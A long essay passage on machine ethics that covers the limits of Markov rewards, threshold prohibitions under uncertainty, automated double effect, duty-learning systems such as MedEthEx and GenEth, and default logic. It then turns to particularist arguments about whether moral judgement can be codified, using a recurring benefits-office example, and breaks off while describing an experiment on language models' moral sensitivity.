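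In nearly every setting they tried, Abel and colleagues found tasks that no Markov reward could express. Each task was a random set of acceptable policies in a small artificial environment, typically with four states and three actions. The share of tasks that a Markov reward could express fell as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists, so a designer could discover the problem before training anything.

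The obstacle disappears if the state includes the relevant history. On Tuesday the program would be in one of two states, "A paid" or "A refused", and the reward could deduct 10 for treating B differently. Both consistent policies would total 0, and both mixtures would total −10. The reward is still Markov, but there are more states. If the program records every decision, after 20 families it could be in any of more than a million states, and it would have to learn what to do in each. This growth is one reason Abel and colleagues doubt that it is reasonable for a program to learn from rewards based on the whole history.

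The office could save space by recording only how it last treated a family on $151, but someone would have to know in advance that this was the part of the past that mattered. A counsellor's promise to give B an answer by Friday, for example, would need its own entry. The office could also keep only income in the state. A and B would then be in the same state, so no policy could treat them differently, but the program could no longer respond if B had a newborn.

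*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) later made these limits more precise, stressing that they concern rewards that are Markov with respect to the same state space in which the designer states the preference. It also discusses two policies that differ only in a state that neither ever reaches. No reward can rank one above the other, because both earn the same total. Suppose that one program would turn away families with foreign surnames and another would not, but no such family ever applies. Anyone judging character would still care about the difference.

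*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that a reward made up of several numbers, instead of one, can characterise any set of policies that always take the same action in the same state. The two families show how a second number can help. Suppose one score gains a point when the office pays A and loses a point when it pays B, and the other score does the reverse. Both scores stay at zero or above only if the office treats the families alike. The office can therefore make equal treatment a condition to satisfy, rather than part of a total to maximise, by requiring both scores to stay at zero or above.

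### Absolute prohibitions when nobody is certain

Some researchers in machine ethics prefer to keep duties out of expected-utility calculations. Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, imagine a hospital robot with enough power to resuscitate the patient in front of it, but not enough to reach its charging station afterwards. If other patients are likely to need resuscitation later, leaving to recharge may maximise expected utility, but Baum and colleagues think the robot should stay and resuscitate the patient.

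A consequentialiser could get the same verdict by giving more weight to the rescue the robot faces now. But Baum and colleagues still want explicit constraints, because people would not trust a robot they had seen drive away from a dying patient, and people want guarantees in advance about what it will never do. An ordinary sum of benefits and harms offers no such guarantee, since a large enough benefit can outweigh any finite harm. Baum and colleagues therefore propose principles, ranked by priority, that restrict which options the robot may choose.

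These principles depend on the actual facts, but the robot may have only probabilities when it has to act. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson, 2006) argues that this is a serious problem for any absolute prohibition. In its example, a skier is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. A prohibition on killing the innocent protects him if he has no idea of the danger, but not if he is causing the avalanche on purpose, and nobody can be sure which is true.

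If the prohibition applies whenever there is any chance that he is innocent, it rules out shooting in practically every case, however strong the evidence and however many people would otherwise die. A similar prohibition on punishing the innocent would stop courts from punishing anyone, since they are never quite certain of guilt. If the prohibition applies only when his innocence is certain, it will almost never apply. The obvious compromise is a threshold that forbids shooting if, say, the chance that he is innocent is 5% or more.

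Smith and Jackson object that thresholds lead to conflicting duties when there is more than one skier. Suppose two skiers on separate slopes each threaten ten people, and each has an independent 4% chance of being innocent. For each shot, the risk of killing an innocent person is below the threshold and ten lives would be saved, so it seems that someone with a rifle ought to take it. But the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or about 7.8%, which is above the threshold, so she ought not to shoot both.

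The benefits office would face the same conflict if it adopted an absolute duty never to refuse a family entitled to help. Income records contain errors, so a refusal can be wrong. If each refusal has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, and the office rules out anything with more than a 5% chance of breaking the duty, it may make any single refusal. But it may not make a hundred, because the chance that at least one is wrong is 63%.

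*Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* (Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, 2008) defends the deontologist by appealing to individualism, the idea that constraints protect people individually. Neither skier faces more than a 4% chance of dying while innocent, so neither has a complaint, and there is no reason to add their risks together. This is a good answer when the risks fall on different people, but it helps less when they fall on the same person. A family that reapplies every month, with a 1% chance of a mistaken refusal each time, has about an 11% chance of at least one in a year. That is above the threshold, although the risk from each decision is below it.

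Martin Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, suggests that philosophers should have looked for the solution by examining the nature of risk instead of refining the nature of rights. He separates risk as a matter of probability from risk as a matter of what would normally happen.

An expected-value calculation cannot reproduce a threshold by assigning a fixed penalty to killing an innocent person. The expected penalty grows in proportion to the probability, so it cannot be zero at 4% and prohibitive at 5%. Dreier's method for absolute duties cannot reproduce a threshold either, because it compares the options on the prohibited act first, so the smallest difference in that act's probability overrides any number of lives. Lazar's approach avoids both problems if the duty has a finite weight, but then the duty is no longer absolute. A programmer can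 implement the threshold as a separate check that removes forbidden options before the program calculates expected values. Someone then has to decide whether 5% is the right figure, and whether the check should apply to each refusal or to everything that happens to one family in a year.

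## Formal logics of intention, duty and exception

A program that removes forbidden options before it compares totals is no longer purely a maximiser. Some researchers have gone further and built programs whose verdicts depend on what someone intends, which duties conflict, or whether a further fact cancels a rule. Dreier's recipe could probably turn each of these programs into a ranking of outcomes, but none of them uses such a ranking to reach its verdicts.

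### Harm as a side effect and harm as a means

Suppose one benefits office refuses the family on $151 under an income limit meant to keep the queue short, and another refuses the same family so that its hardship will deter other applicants. The forecast for the family is the same, but many people would judge the second office more harshly. The doctrine of double effect supports them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, it sometimes permits causing a harm as an unintended side effect of a good result, even though it would forbid causing the same harm as a means to that result.

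Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, restated the doctrine as conditions for a theorem prover, a program that works out what follows from a set of statements. An action complies with the doctrine if it meets five conditions:

1. No rule forbids the action.
2. Its net benefit exceeds a chosen threshold.
3. The agent intends at least one good effect and no bad effect.
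4. No bad effect is a means to a good one.
5. If there are bad effects, the agent would rather not have had to act.

They left the fifth condition out of their program, because it requires hard computations about what the agent would prefer if things were different. In simplified notation, the other four are:

Complies(a) ⇔ ¬Forbidden(a) ∧ Net(a) > γ ∧ ∃g Intends(g) ∧ ¬∃b Intends(b) ∧ ¬∃b,g Means(b, g)

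Here *a* is the action, *g* a good effect, *b* a bad effect and γ the threshold. The symbols ⇔, ¬, ∧ and ∃ mean "exactly when", "not", "and" and "there is".

To decide whether a harm is a means, the program deletes every statement about the people or things the harm involves. It then checks whether the good effect would still happen. If so, the harm is a side effect, and if not, it is a means.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tried this on two trolley problems. In both, a runaway trolley is heading for two people who cannot move in time. In the first, the agent can switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the second, the agent can stop the trolley by pushing that person in front of it, which will kill him. Each death has a value of −1, and the threshold is 0.5.

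Switching the trolley to the side track passes the test. No rule in the program forbids it, and one person dies instead of two, for a net benefit of 1. The agent intends to save the pair and doesn't intend the third person's death. If the program removes the third person from the scenario, the trolley still goes down the side track and the pair still survive, so his death is a side effect.

Pushing gets the same results on the first three conditions. But if the program deletes the third person, nothing stops the trolley, and the pair die. His death therefore counts as a means, and pushing fails. Both cases have the same death toll, so a program that only added up deaths would treat them alike.

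Govindarajulu and Bringsjord supplied the agent's intentions by writing in a duty to save the pair and a rule that agents intend to do what they correctly believe to be their duty in a situation they know they are in. They would have preferred the agent to derive the duty from more basic premises, but point out that experimenters also tell human subjects explicitly to save the people on the track. As a result, the program finds no intention to kill even in the agent who pushes, so only the test for means, not the condition about intentions, distinguishes the two cases.

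Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that this test is far from perfect. Suppose the switch is locked and the person on the side track shouts out the code. Deleting him also deletes the code, so the pair die. The program therefore counts his death as a means of saving them, even though his knowledge saved them and his death helped nobody.

Pushing raises the opposite worry, because someone who pushed the man could claim to have needed only his body on the track and to have hoped that he would survive. The death seems too close to what the pusher intended for this excuse to work, but "too close" is hard to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this "problem of closeness" among the criticisms of the doctrine. The program avoids the problem only because it deletes the whole man, and so cannot separate the effect of his body from the effect of his death.

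Anyone checking a real machine would have to discover its intentions instead of writing them in. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a human or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intended to kill this one. Only the other car complies with the doctrine, although both had the same options and the same values for outcomes. An inspector who sees only what the cars do cannot tell them apart. She could have each car report its intentions, but she would have to trust the reports.

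### Learning from experts how duties rank

W. D. Ross listed seven prima facie duties: to keep promises, make amends for wrongs, return favours, treat people as they deserve, do good, avoid harm and improve oneself. When they conflict, he left the decision to intuition. Anderson and colleagues objected that people can then justify whatever they feel like doing by declaring that the duty supporting it matters most. They kept several duties but had a program learn how to settle conflicts from cases on which ethicists agree.

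Their program MedEthEx covers one medical dilemma. A competent adult patient has refused a treatment, and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The dilemma involves three duties: avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. An ethicist scores both actions on each duty, from −2 for seriously violating it to +2 for satisfying it as fully as possible.

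For autonomy, trying again always scores −1. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if it is fully autonomous and +1 if it isn't. A refusal is fully autonomous only if the patient understands the situation well enough and is sufficiently free of outside pressure and of internal constraints such as pain or irrational fear.

The program learned from four cases. Each number below is the score for accepting the refusal minus the score for trying again, so a negative number means that trying again scored higher.

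| What the patient refuses, and why | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Autonomy | Experts' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A life-saving antibiotic, because of long-standing religious beliefs | −4 | −4 | +3 | Accept |
| 2. Medication that would only ease the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours | 0 | −2 | +2 | Accept |
| 3. Chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, because he has convinced himself he has no cancer | −2 | −2 | +2 | Try again |
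| 4. Safe surgery on a large facial growth, because he is depressed and resigned to being an outcast | 0 | −4 | +2 | Try again |

A simpler program that gave each duty a fixed positive weight and picked the action with the highest weighted total could not reproduce these verdicts. Let H, G and A be the weights for avoiding harm, doing good and autonomy. For accepting to score higher in case 1, 3A must exceed 4H + 4G, so H + G must be less than three quarters of A. For trying again to score higher in case 3, 2H + 2G must exceed 2A, so H + G must be more than A. Both can't be true if A is positive. Dyoub and colleagues describe MedEthEx as choosing the action with the greatest weighted sum, but Anderson and colleagues rejected such weights because they could not express how the duties relate.

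They used inductive logic programming instead, a method that searches for logical rules to fit a set of examples. Each verdict supplies a positive example, in which the right action beats the wrong one, and a negative example with the two swapped. The program then looks for conditions that together cover all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Each condition sets a minimum difference between the two actions' scores on each duty, and an action is preferable if it meets at least one condition. From case 3, the program learned to prefer an action that scores at least 1 point better on avoiding harm and at most 2 points worse on autonomy. This condition doesn't apply to trying again in case 1, which is 3 points worse on autonomy.

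In words, the principle it learned is that a health worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would mean either any preventable harm or the loss of a large benefit. The dilemma has 18 possible cases, with three levels of harm, three of lost benefit and two of autonomy. The principle accepts all nine fully autonomous refusals. It handles the other nine as follows:

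| If the worker accepts the refusal | No benefit lost | Some benefit lost | Large benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preventable harm | Accept | Accept | Try again |
| Some preventable harm | Try again | Try again | Try again |
| Severe preventable harm | Try again | Try again | Try again |

The principle seems reasonable, and Anderson and colleagues think it supports Ross's view that avoiding harm matters more than doing good. But a single point of the autonomy score can change the doctor's decision. Suppose the patient who refuses the antibiotic has misunderstood what his religion teaches. The doctor lets him die if the ethicist scores accepting his refusal as +2, but tries again if she scores it as +1. The program has an interface that derives such scores from health workers' answers to questions, but it relies on what ethicists have already told the designers about the dilemma.

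Anderson and Anderson (2014) extended the method to other kinds of dilemma in *GenEth*, which starts without a list of duties. Ethicists add the relevant features as they enter cases. The example is a car that can take control from its driver. In the first case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object, and the car should leave her in control. In the second, the driver keeps drifting out of the lane with nothing ahead, and the car should take over. The ethicists score both cases on collisions, lane-keeping and the driver's autonomy. They add the speed limit and imminent harm to people only in the third case, in which the driver is speeding to a hospital.

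GenEth can detect a missing feature when two cases have the same scores but opposite verdicts. It reports a contradiction, and the ethicists must either find a feature that separates the cases or score the existing ones more finely. Suppose the counsellors pay one family on $151 and refuse another with identical scores. GenEth would report the contradiction, which might lead someone to remember that the first family had a newborn. It could not supply that fact itself, and it would find no contradiction if the counsellors had overlooked the baby and refused both families.

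The principle can also be badly wrong until GenEth is given a case that exposes the error. After four cases, an action counts as preferable if it does better on lane-keeping or on avoiding collisions. It also counts as preferable if it is at most 1 point worse on lane-keeping, 1 point worse on autonomy and 3 points worse on preventing imminent harm. In Anderson and Anderson's sixth case, a person is in front of the car and the driver hasn't begun to brake. The ethicists score leaving the driver in control as 2 points better on autonomy and 2 points worse on preventing harm, with no other difference, so the car should leave the driver in control according to the four-case principle. GenEth corrects this only after an ethicist enters the case with the opposite verdict.

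Anderson and Anderson also compared GenEth's principles with ethicists' judgement in what they call an Ethical Turing Test. The ethicists agreed with the system on 123 of 140 questions (about 88%). Anderson and Anderson think machines should not decide where ethicists disagree. Tolmeijer and colleagues reply that a decision not to act also has moral implications. A program that waits for the experts to agree may be as bad for a family with no food as one that refuses.

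### Rules that further facts can defeat

The most common kind of exception arises when an office has a sound rule, but one more fact makes it the wrong rule to follow. Ross's duties and the doctrine of double effect barely cover this kind of exception, which logicians study as defeasible reasoning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, an argument is defeasible if it is rationally compelling but its conclusion could be false even if its premises are true, so additional information may defeat it.

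Classical logic does not allow this, because whatever follows from a set of statements still follows when someone adds more. If the office's program contains the rule that the office must refuse everyone above the limit, then the office must refuse the family on $151, whatever other information the program receives. Adding a statement that the office must not refuse this family produces a contradiction, and in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction.

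The office could write the exception into the rule and refuse anyone above the limit unless the excess is trivial and the hardship severe. But a program using classical logic could then refuse a family only after proving that the exception didn't apply. If a file contained nothing about hardship, the program would reach no verdict. Default logic, which Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980, solves this by letting a program draw the usual conclusion unless the information it has shows that an exception applies.

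In *Reasons as Defaults* (2007), the philosopher John Horty uses default logic to explain what reasons are. A default is a rule of the form "if A, then normally B". When A holds, it triggers the default and becomes a reason for B. Defaults can conflict. In a well-known example, Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans normally aren't, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Without a ranking, the logic allows either conclusion about Nixon. A review of Horty's later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, also titled *Reasons as Defaults*, explains that if the default about Quakers has priority, the logic allows only the conclusion that he is a pacifist.

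A program of this kind accepts a default if the facts trigger it, nothing already accepted contradicts its conclusion, and no higher-ranked default that the facts trigger supports the opposite. The benefits office could start with three defaults:

- D1: If the income is above the limit, refuse.
- D2: If the income is above the limit by a trivial amount and refusing would cause severe hardship, pay. D2 outranks D1.
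- D3: If the family hid the excess by fraud, ignore D2.

The office can allow for its own mistakes by adding another default, D4, under which it ignores D3 if its own form told the family to leave that income out. Each row of this table adds a fact to the row above.

| New fact | What happens to the defaults | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The income is above the limit | Only D1 applies | Refuse |
| The excess is $1 and the hardship would be severe | D2 outranks D1 | Pay |
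| The family hid the excess | D3 removes D2, so nothing defeats D1 | Refuse |
| The office's form told them to leave it out | D4 removes D3, so D2 applies again | Pay |

The verdict changes three times, although the defaults stay the same and the earlier facts remain true. The table contains no totals. Only the second row requires a forecast, of how refusing would affect the family.

D2 gives the office a reason to pay that is stronger than its reason to refuse. D3 gives it no new reason to refuse, and only stops the hardship from counting as a reason to pay. Philosophers call this undercutting. The office could instead have written a top-ranked default that says "if the family committed fraud, refuse", which gives the same verdict in the third row. But the two rules would treat another family differently if it had an income of $140 and fraudulently declared $130, which would entitle it to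 the stamps at either income. The top-ranked default would refuse this family, while D3 would not affect it, since the family doesn't need D2. The office has to decide whether fraud forfeits the benefit or only the claim to leniency, a choice it might not have noticed if it had left the rule in ordinary English.

Horty also lets a program use default reasoning to work out the ranking. One default might rank newer directives above older ones, and another might rank state rules above local ones. If an old state rule conflicts with a new local one, the program needs a further ranking to decide between these two defaults.

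He applies the theory to Jonathan Dancy's argument that morality doesn't depend on general principles because a fact can be a reason in one case and not in another. The family's hardship is a reason to pay in the second row and no reason in the third, yet the same general defaults produce both results. This kind of variation therefore doesn't by itself show that rules are impossible. Whether anyone could ever complete the list is a separate question.

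A program can also learn defeasible rules from examples. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, describe how to do this for a customer-service chatbot. A trainer enters a request and an answer, lists the relevant facts and labels the answer as ethical or unethical. In the first example, the chatbot claims without evidence that a product is a healthy way to lose weight, and the trainer labels the answer unethical. The program's first rule is too broad, because it treats every answer as unethical. After a second example, in which an acceptable answer is supported by evidence, the program narrows the rule to answers without supporting evidence.

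The next unethical answer exploits the customer's emotions and spreads a false belief. The acceptable answer after it exploits emotions without spreading a false belief. From these, the program learns a rule that spreading false beliefs is unethical, and the rule doesn't mention emotions. Dyoub and colleagues had said that provoking fear or anger to manipulate customers is also unethical, but the rule learned from their own labels doesn't forbid it. Their experiment used a small set of examples, so more cases might have fixed this. Still, the program could learn only from the facts and verdicts that the trainer typed in.

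### Proofs about descriptions

One advantage of such systems is that people can prove things about them in advance. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) describes ETHAN, a system for unmanned aircraft in emergencies. A planner proposes several plans and lists the ethical principles each would violate, such as by causing a collision or breaking the rules of the air. ETHAN then chooses a plan using a policy that ranks the violations. Its developers used model checking, which explores all the states a program can reach, to verify that ETHAN violates a principle only when every other plan is worse.

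A benefits office could likewise prove, before anyone applies, that its program will never refuse a family recorded as below the limit. Testing the program on past files could not provide this kind of guarantee, which Baum and colleagues wanted for their hospital robot.

The logic doesn't favour any moral theory. In their 2020 survey, Dyoub and colleagues describe a project that gave a theorem prover several ethical codes for a hospital with two patients. The harshest code requires ending the first patient's life support to obtain organs for five other people, and delaying the second patient's expensive pain medication to save money. Under the most benevolent code, neither happens. The prover can work out what each code requires, but a valid proof from the harsh code doesn't justify that code.

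The proofs also depend on descriptions supplied from outside the formal system. Dennis and Fisher note that the case studies for the systems they survey either use very simple ways of establishing the facts or have an oracle supply them in a suitable form. For example, an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons checks each attack against the laws of war, but its designers assume it can already identify its target. There is also little theory about which features to include. A later version of GenEth, which controlled a simulated robot, treated "readiness" (mostly the battery charge) and "good" as two features of the same kind.

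The office's program needs the facts "trivial excess" and "severe hardship". One dollar is surely trivial, but someone must decide about $5 and $20. Severe hardship is more difficult to establish because it lies in the future. The program has only a probability for it, but D2 requires a yes or no. If the forecast gives the family a 0.30 chance of severe hardship, the office must decide whether that is enough to trigger D2, because the logic sets no threshold.

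A language model could read the counsellor's notes and enter the facts for her, which might save a lot of work and would let people state cases in ordinary language. But the prover would not check whether the entries were correct. If the model recorded an excess of $250 as trivial, the program would pay the family on $400, and every step of its proof would still be valid.

Missing entries are harder to spot than wrong ones. A default applies unless a known fact blocks it, so the program treats a family with unrecorded hardship the same as a family with none. If the counsellor forgets to ask the family on $151 whether they have food at home, D2 doesn't apply. The program refuses them and gives D1 as the reason, but that explanation doesn't show that she forgot to ask.

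## Noticing what matters, and whether it can be written down as rules

If counsellors forget to ask about food, the office can add a rule telling them to ask. It can add another about newborns, and another about applicants who are too proud to mention that they sleep in a car. Many philosophers think judgement is uncodifiable, meaning that the office could keep adding rules indefinitely and never cover everything a good counsellor notices. They give several arguments, and some raise much bigger problems than others for a machine that learns from examples.

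### Rules for applying rules

One argument goes back to Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). A rule covers a kind of case, so anyone applying it has to judge whether the case in front of her is of that kind. A second rule about how to apply the first would also require judgement, as would a third, so at some point she has to apply a rule without help from another. Kant concluded that judgement is a talent that people can practise but cannot acquire from instruction. He remarked that a doctor or a judge may know many excellent rules and still stumble in using them.

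In 1958, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids people to take vehicles into a park. The rule plainly covers ordinary cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. The town could define a vehicle as anything with wheels that carries a person, but this would ban prams and wheelchairs, so the town would have to add an exception for them. The park attendant would still have to decide whether to admit someone carrying a skateboard.

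An ambulance is certainly a vehicle, but the attendant should let it through to reach someone having a heart attack. Here she has to recognise that the rule needs an exception, which is a different problem from deciding what counts as a vehicle. The benefits office can face both problems with one family. If $5 of the $151 was a loan from a neighbour, the counsellor has to decide whether a loan is income and, if it is, whether to pay anyway.

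Kant's regress shows that a person who consults rules also needs an ability to apply them that doesn't come from consulting more rules. It leaves open whether some set of rules would match her verdicts. Most people can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without consulting a rule, yet a linguist may be able to write down the rule it breaks. In a computer, the regress ends in a mechanism, much as it has to end in some trained ability in a person. The circuits compare 151 with 150 without looking up how to compare numbers. This doesn't settle whether the program would go on to treat the neighbour's loan as a good counsellor would.

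### Seeing what a situation calls for

John McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979) is the classic modern defence of uncodifiability. McDowell says a kind person is reliably sensitive to what other people's situations require of her. He counts this sensitivity as knowledge, but thinks nobody could write its content down as a code. However subtle the rules, there would be cases where applying them mechanically struck her as wrong. Her view may never have been one that a formula could capture, so this need not mean she had changed her mind. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), McDowell writes that one knows what to do "by being a certain kind of person", and not by applying universal principles.

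McDowell expected readers to object that judgements about many different cases can be consistent only if a rule lies behind them. He answers with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil learns to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 and does so correctly up to 1,000. Then she writes 1,004 and 1,008, thinking that she is carrying on in the same way. Every example her teacher gave is consistent with what she is doing. A formula might not help, because she could misunderstand that too. The rest of us agree on 1,002 because we share a sense of what counts as doing the same thing again, and he thinks our agreement has no firmer basis than that. He concludes that if arithmetic can be rational on this basis, moral judgement can be too.

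The comparison with arithmetic creates a problem for McDowell. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if skill with any concept goes beyond rules, then he has found nothing distinctive about morality. This also weakens the argument against machines. "Bicycle" is a concept, and programs have learned to recognise bicycles in photographs although nobody wrote down how a bicycle looks from every angle. An argument that allows for those programs cannot by itself rule out one that recognises cruelty.

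The comparison between moral judgement and sight is also limited because people can judge cases they cannot see. A good counsellor can say what she would do about a hypothetical family on $400. Groff and Symons (2023) put the general case more cautiously than many sceptics do. They claim that Aristotle's notion of full virtue resists a "straightforwardly algorithmic treatment", and that this helps us see what the limits of artificial wisdom might be.

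### Facts that change sides

McDowell's argument raises the question of why codes of conduct keep failing. Moral particularists deny that morality depends on principles. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, the chief motive for this view is the observation that principles commonly have exceptions, which often have exceptions themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* says that particularists see principles as "at best crutches" that a morally sensitive person would not require.

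Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, explains the exceptions by arguing that the same fact can count for an action in one case and against it in another. Philosophers call this idea holism about reasons. Levine describes one of Dancy's examples in *Jonathan Dancy's particularism*. Having borrowed something is normally a reason to return it, but it would be wrong to return it to a lender who had stolen it. Holism also covers undercutting, as when a joke's cruelty means that its humour gives you no reason to tell it.

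In the benefits office, the one-dollar gap normally favours paying, because it shows that the family is almost as poor as families who qualify. But suppose the father earns $170 and tried to get under the limit by asking his employer to hold back $19 until next month, miscounting by a dollar. The gap is then a sign of manipulation and counts against him.

Generalists, who think that morality does depend on principles, can accept all this. A fact may count for an action in one case and against it in another, but still follow a regular pattern, and the default logic in the previous section is one way to write down such patterns. Kant arguably accepted holism. On this reading, the fact that an action would make someone happy counts in its favour if the happiness is consistent with the moral law, and otherwise counts for nothing. Dancy responds that if reasons are holistic, any principle that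 happened to fit them would be a "cosmic accident". Generalists reply that this depends on what goodness is. For instance, if being good simply is being a pleasure without malice, it is no accident that malicious pleasures are never good.

Holism and uncodifiability are therefore separate claims. Cullity (2018) points out that philosophers have held each without the other. Roger Crisp and Joseph Raz deny that any finite set of exceptionless principles specifies when a verdict is justified, but they also argue against the holist idea that a reason for an act in one case can be a reason against it in another. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith are prepared to accept that idea but think there are such principles. Someone building a moral machine could likewise accept everything Dancy says about borrowed items and keep looking for those principles.

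Berker's *Particular Reasons* stresses that particularism is a strong claim, since it holds that no finite number of principles can capture morality. Moral judgement can be described as a function that takes all the reasons in a case, for and against, and returns a verdict. The expected-value formula is a simple function of this kind because it works by addition. Particularists have to say that the true function cannot be finitely stated. Berker argues that this makes it unclear what they mean when they say that a family's hardship "counts in favour" of paying, since they cannot say in general how counting in favour affects the verdict.

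Richard Holton proposed a compromise. Every verdict follows from some principle, but each principle includes a clause meaning "and that's it", so it applies only if no other principle supersedes it given the facts. For example, refusing a family is right if the family is above the limit and that's it. No finite set of such principles covers every case. To apply one, the counsellor has to be able to tell that nothing else about the family matters, which the default-logic program assumed about every file.

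### How anyone could learn the concept

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, first published in 2000, Jackson, Pettit and Smith start from the way our verdict on an act changes as we are given more plain description of what happened. We hear that someone broke a promise and think she did wrong. Then we learn that she had to break it to save a life, and decide she did right. Then we learn that many more people died as a result, and return to our original verdict.

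Their argument against particularism starts from how children learn the words "right" and "wrong". Children meet only a limited number of examples, yet they go on to use the words for actions they have never come across, and largely agree with other people about them. If right actions had nothing in common that anyone could describe in non-moral terms, the examples would give no guidance about new cases. Since people do learn the words, right actions must share a pattern, even if nobody has managed to state it.

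This creates a dilemma for anyone who argues that machines can't model moral judgement because it can't be codified. If there is no pattern in good judgements, it is a mystery how the counsellor learned to make them. If there is one, a learning algorithm might find it too, without having to express it as rules a person could read.

Particularists reply that the pattern need not be visible in non-moral terms. Bringing soup to a sick neighbour is kind, and so is refusing to lend money to a friend who would spend it on heroin. These actions have little in common physically, but anyone who understands the point of kindness can see the resemblance and extend it to new cases. The underlying claim, which Tsu (2013) calls the shapeless thesis in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, is that the actions to which a moral word correctly applies have no natural feature in common. Jackson and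 his colleagues argue that this violates the platitude that words apply to things because of how the things are. Tsu finds their argument inconclusive and defends shapeless particularism as a "live option".

The thesis has a weaker and a stronger version. On the weaker version, the meaning of "kind" does not include a description of what kind actions have in common, but someone who already knew which actions were kind might still discover one. On the stronger version, there is no such description to discover. Particularists need the stronger version to resist the dilemma, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that settling whether it is true seems to require more than theorising about moral concepts.

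Machine learning could supply some of the missing evidence. Researchers could describe many cases without moral words, train a program on good judges' verdicts about some of them, and test it on others that look quite different. If the program did well, that would be a reason to think the verdicts follow a pattern in the non-moral facts. A program that did badly might only have been too small or have seen too few examples.

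Even if a machine gave good verdicts in every case, moral judgement might still be uncodifiable in the sense that interests philosophers, because that depends on what counts as a rule. Suppose each file in the benefits office has at most 1,000 characters, drawn from a set of 100. There are then about 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible files, and a finite table could give a verdict on each. Nobody would call this table a set of moral principles. Particularists and generalists typically agree that two cases cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. This guarantees that there are huge generalisations linking non-moral facts to verdicts, but both sides typically agree that these are not principles, because they are full of irrelevant detail and explain nothing. A trained program is vastly smaller than the table, but its millions of numbers explain little more.

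Some generalists also argue from practical wisdom. A wise person judges reliably in many kinds of new circumstances, and they think this would be impossible unless a finite number of considerations affected one another in regular ways. Particularists can reply that wisdom is less reliable than these generalists assume, and that a wise person's skill may fail in circumstances unlike any she has met. This reply seems right, but makes it harder for particularists to object that a trained program fails on cases unlike its examples.

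Kellogg, in *The Snake and the Roundabout*, uses examples from law to support a middle position that treats particularism and generalism as stages of inquiry. A new kind of problem looks shapeless at first, but as similar situations recur, people develop shared practices and then ways to describe them. Hart's town might argue about electric scooters for a few years before settling on a rule. If Kellogg is right, people create some of the patterns by deciding cases, and a program trained before the first scooter arrived would have had no such pattern to learn.

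### Whether the argument reaches learned systems

Joris Graff applied this line of thought to machines in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents* (*Ethics and Information Technology*, 2024). Moral sensitivity is the ability to pick out the morally relevant features of an unsorted situation. Graff argues that systems built on fixed rules are too rigid to have it, and that systems that learn from examples may generalise in the wrong way because they do not share what Wittgenstein called a form of life, the background of human activities and reactions against which we learn from examples.

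The objection to fixed rules is hard to answer, since the programs of the previous section could use only the features that somebody had entered. The objection to learned systems is the same as the problem of the pupil who writes 1,004. Suppose a program learns from files in which counsellors often paid families slightly over the limit. It may have learned to pay when the excess is small, when the notes mention a child, or when the application arrived on a Friday. All three rules may fit the old files equally well, and the program's decisions won't show which one it learned until it handles a file where the rules lead to different results.

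This is a serious risk, but it doesn't show that a learned system cannot be morally sensitive. Language models have more to go on than a pupil with four numbers, because they learn from an enormous amount of writing by people who do share a form of life, including a lot of argument about when to make exceptions. Reading about hunger is different from being hungry, and the difference might affect how a model extends what it has learned, but we can find out only by trying it on new cases. Good answers on a thousand cases don't guarantee a good answer on the next. The same is true of a newly trained counsellor, though we have some extra reason to trust her, since her body and upbringing resemble those of the people who trained her.

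*Embodied AI and Artificial Moral Agency* considers how hormones, metabolism, feelings and interoception (the sense of one's own internal bodily state) contribute to moral sensitivity, and how plausible it is that machines could emulate them. Even if people notice another person's distress through these processes, a machine without them would not necessarily overlook it.

### Finding the relevant facts in a cluttered story

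Most tests of language models' moral judgement reveal little about whether the models notice what matters, because the people who write the test cases have already picked out the relevant facts. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) lists the ways in which writers do this. They leave out background details and anything striking but irrelevant, such as the weather. They use words like "steal" and "lie" that flag what is at stake, and they end with an explicit dilemma. Readers also assume that whatever a writer mentions is relevant. For example, "A family in need is one dollar above the limit" contains two facts, both of them relevant.

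Kilov and colleagues ran one experiment with such ready-made cases and another with messier ones. For the first, they took 12 short stories from published research, including one about a man who cannot afford the drug that would save his dying wife. For each story, six language models and a group of lay people listed up to five morally relevant features, divided 100 points among those features by importance, explained why each mattered, recommended an action, and named any further information that would help.

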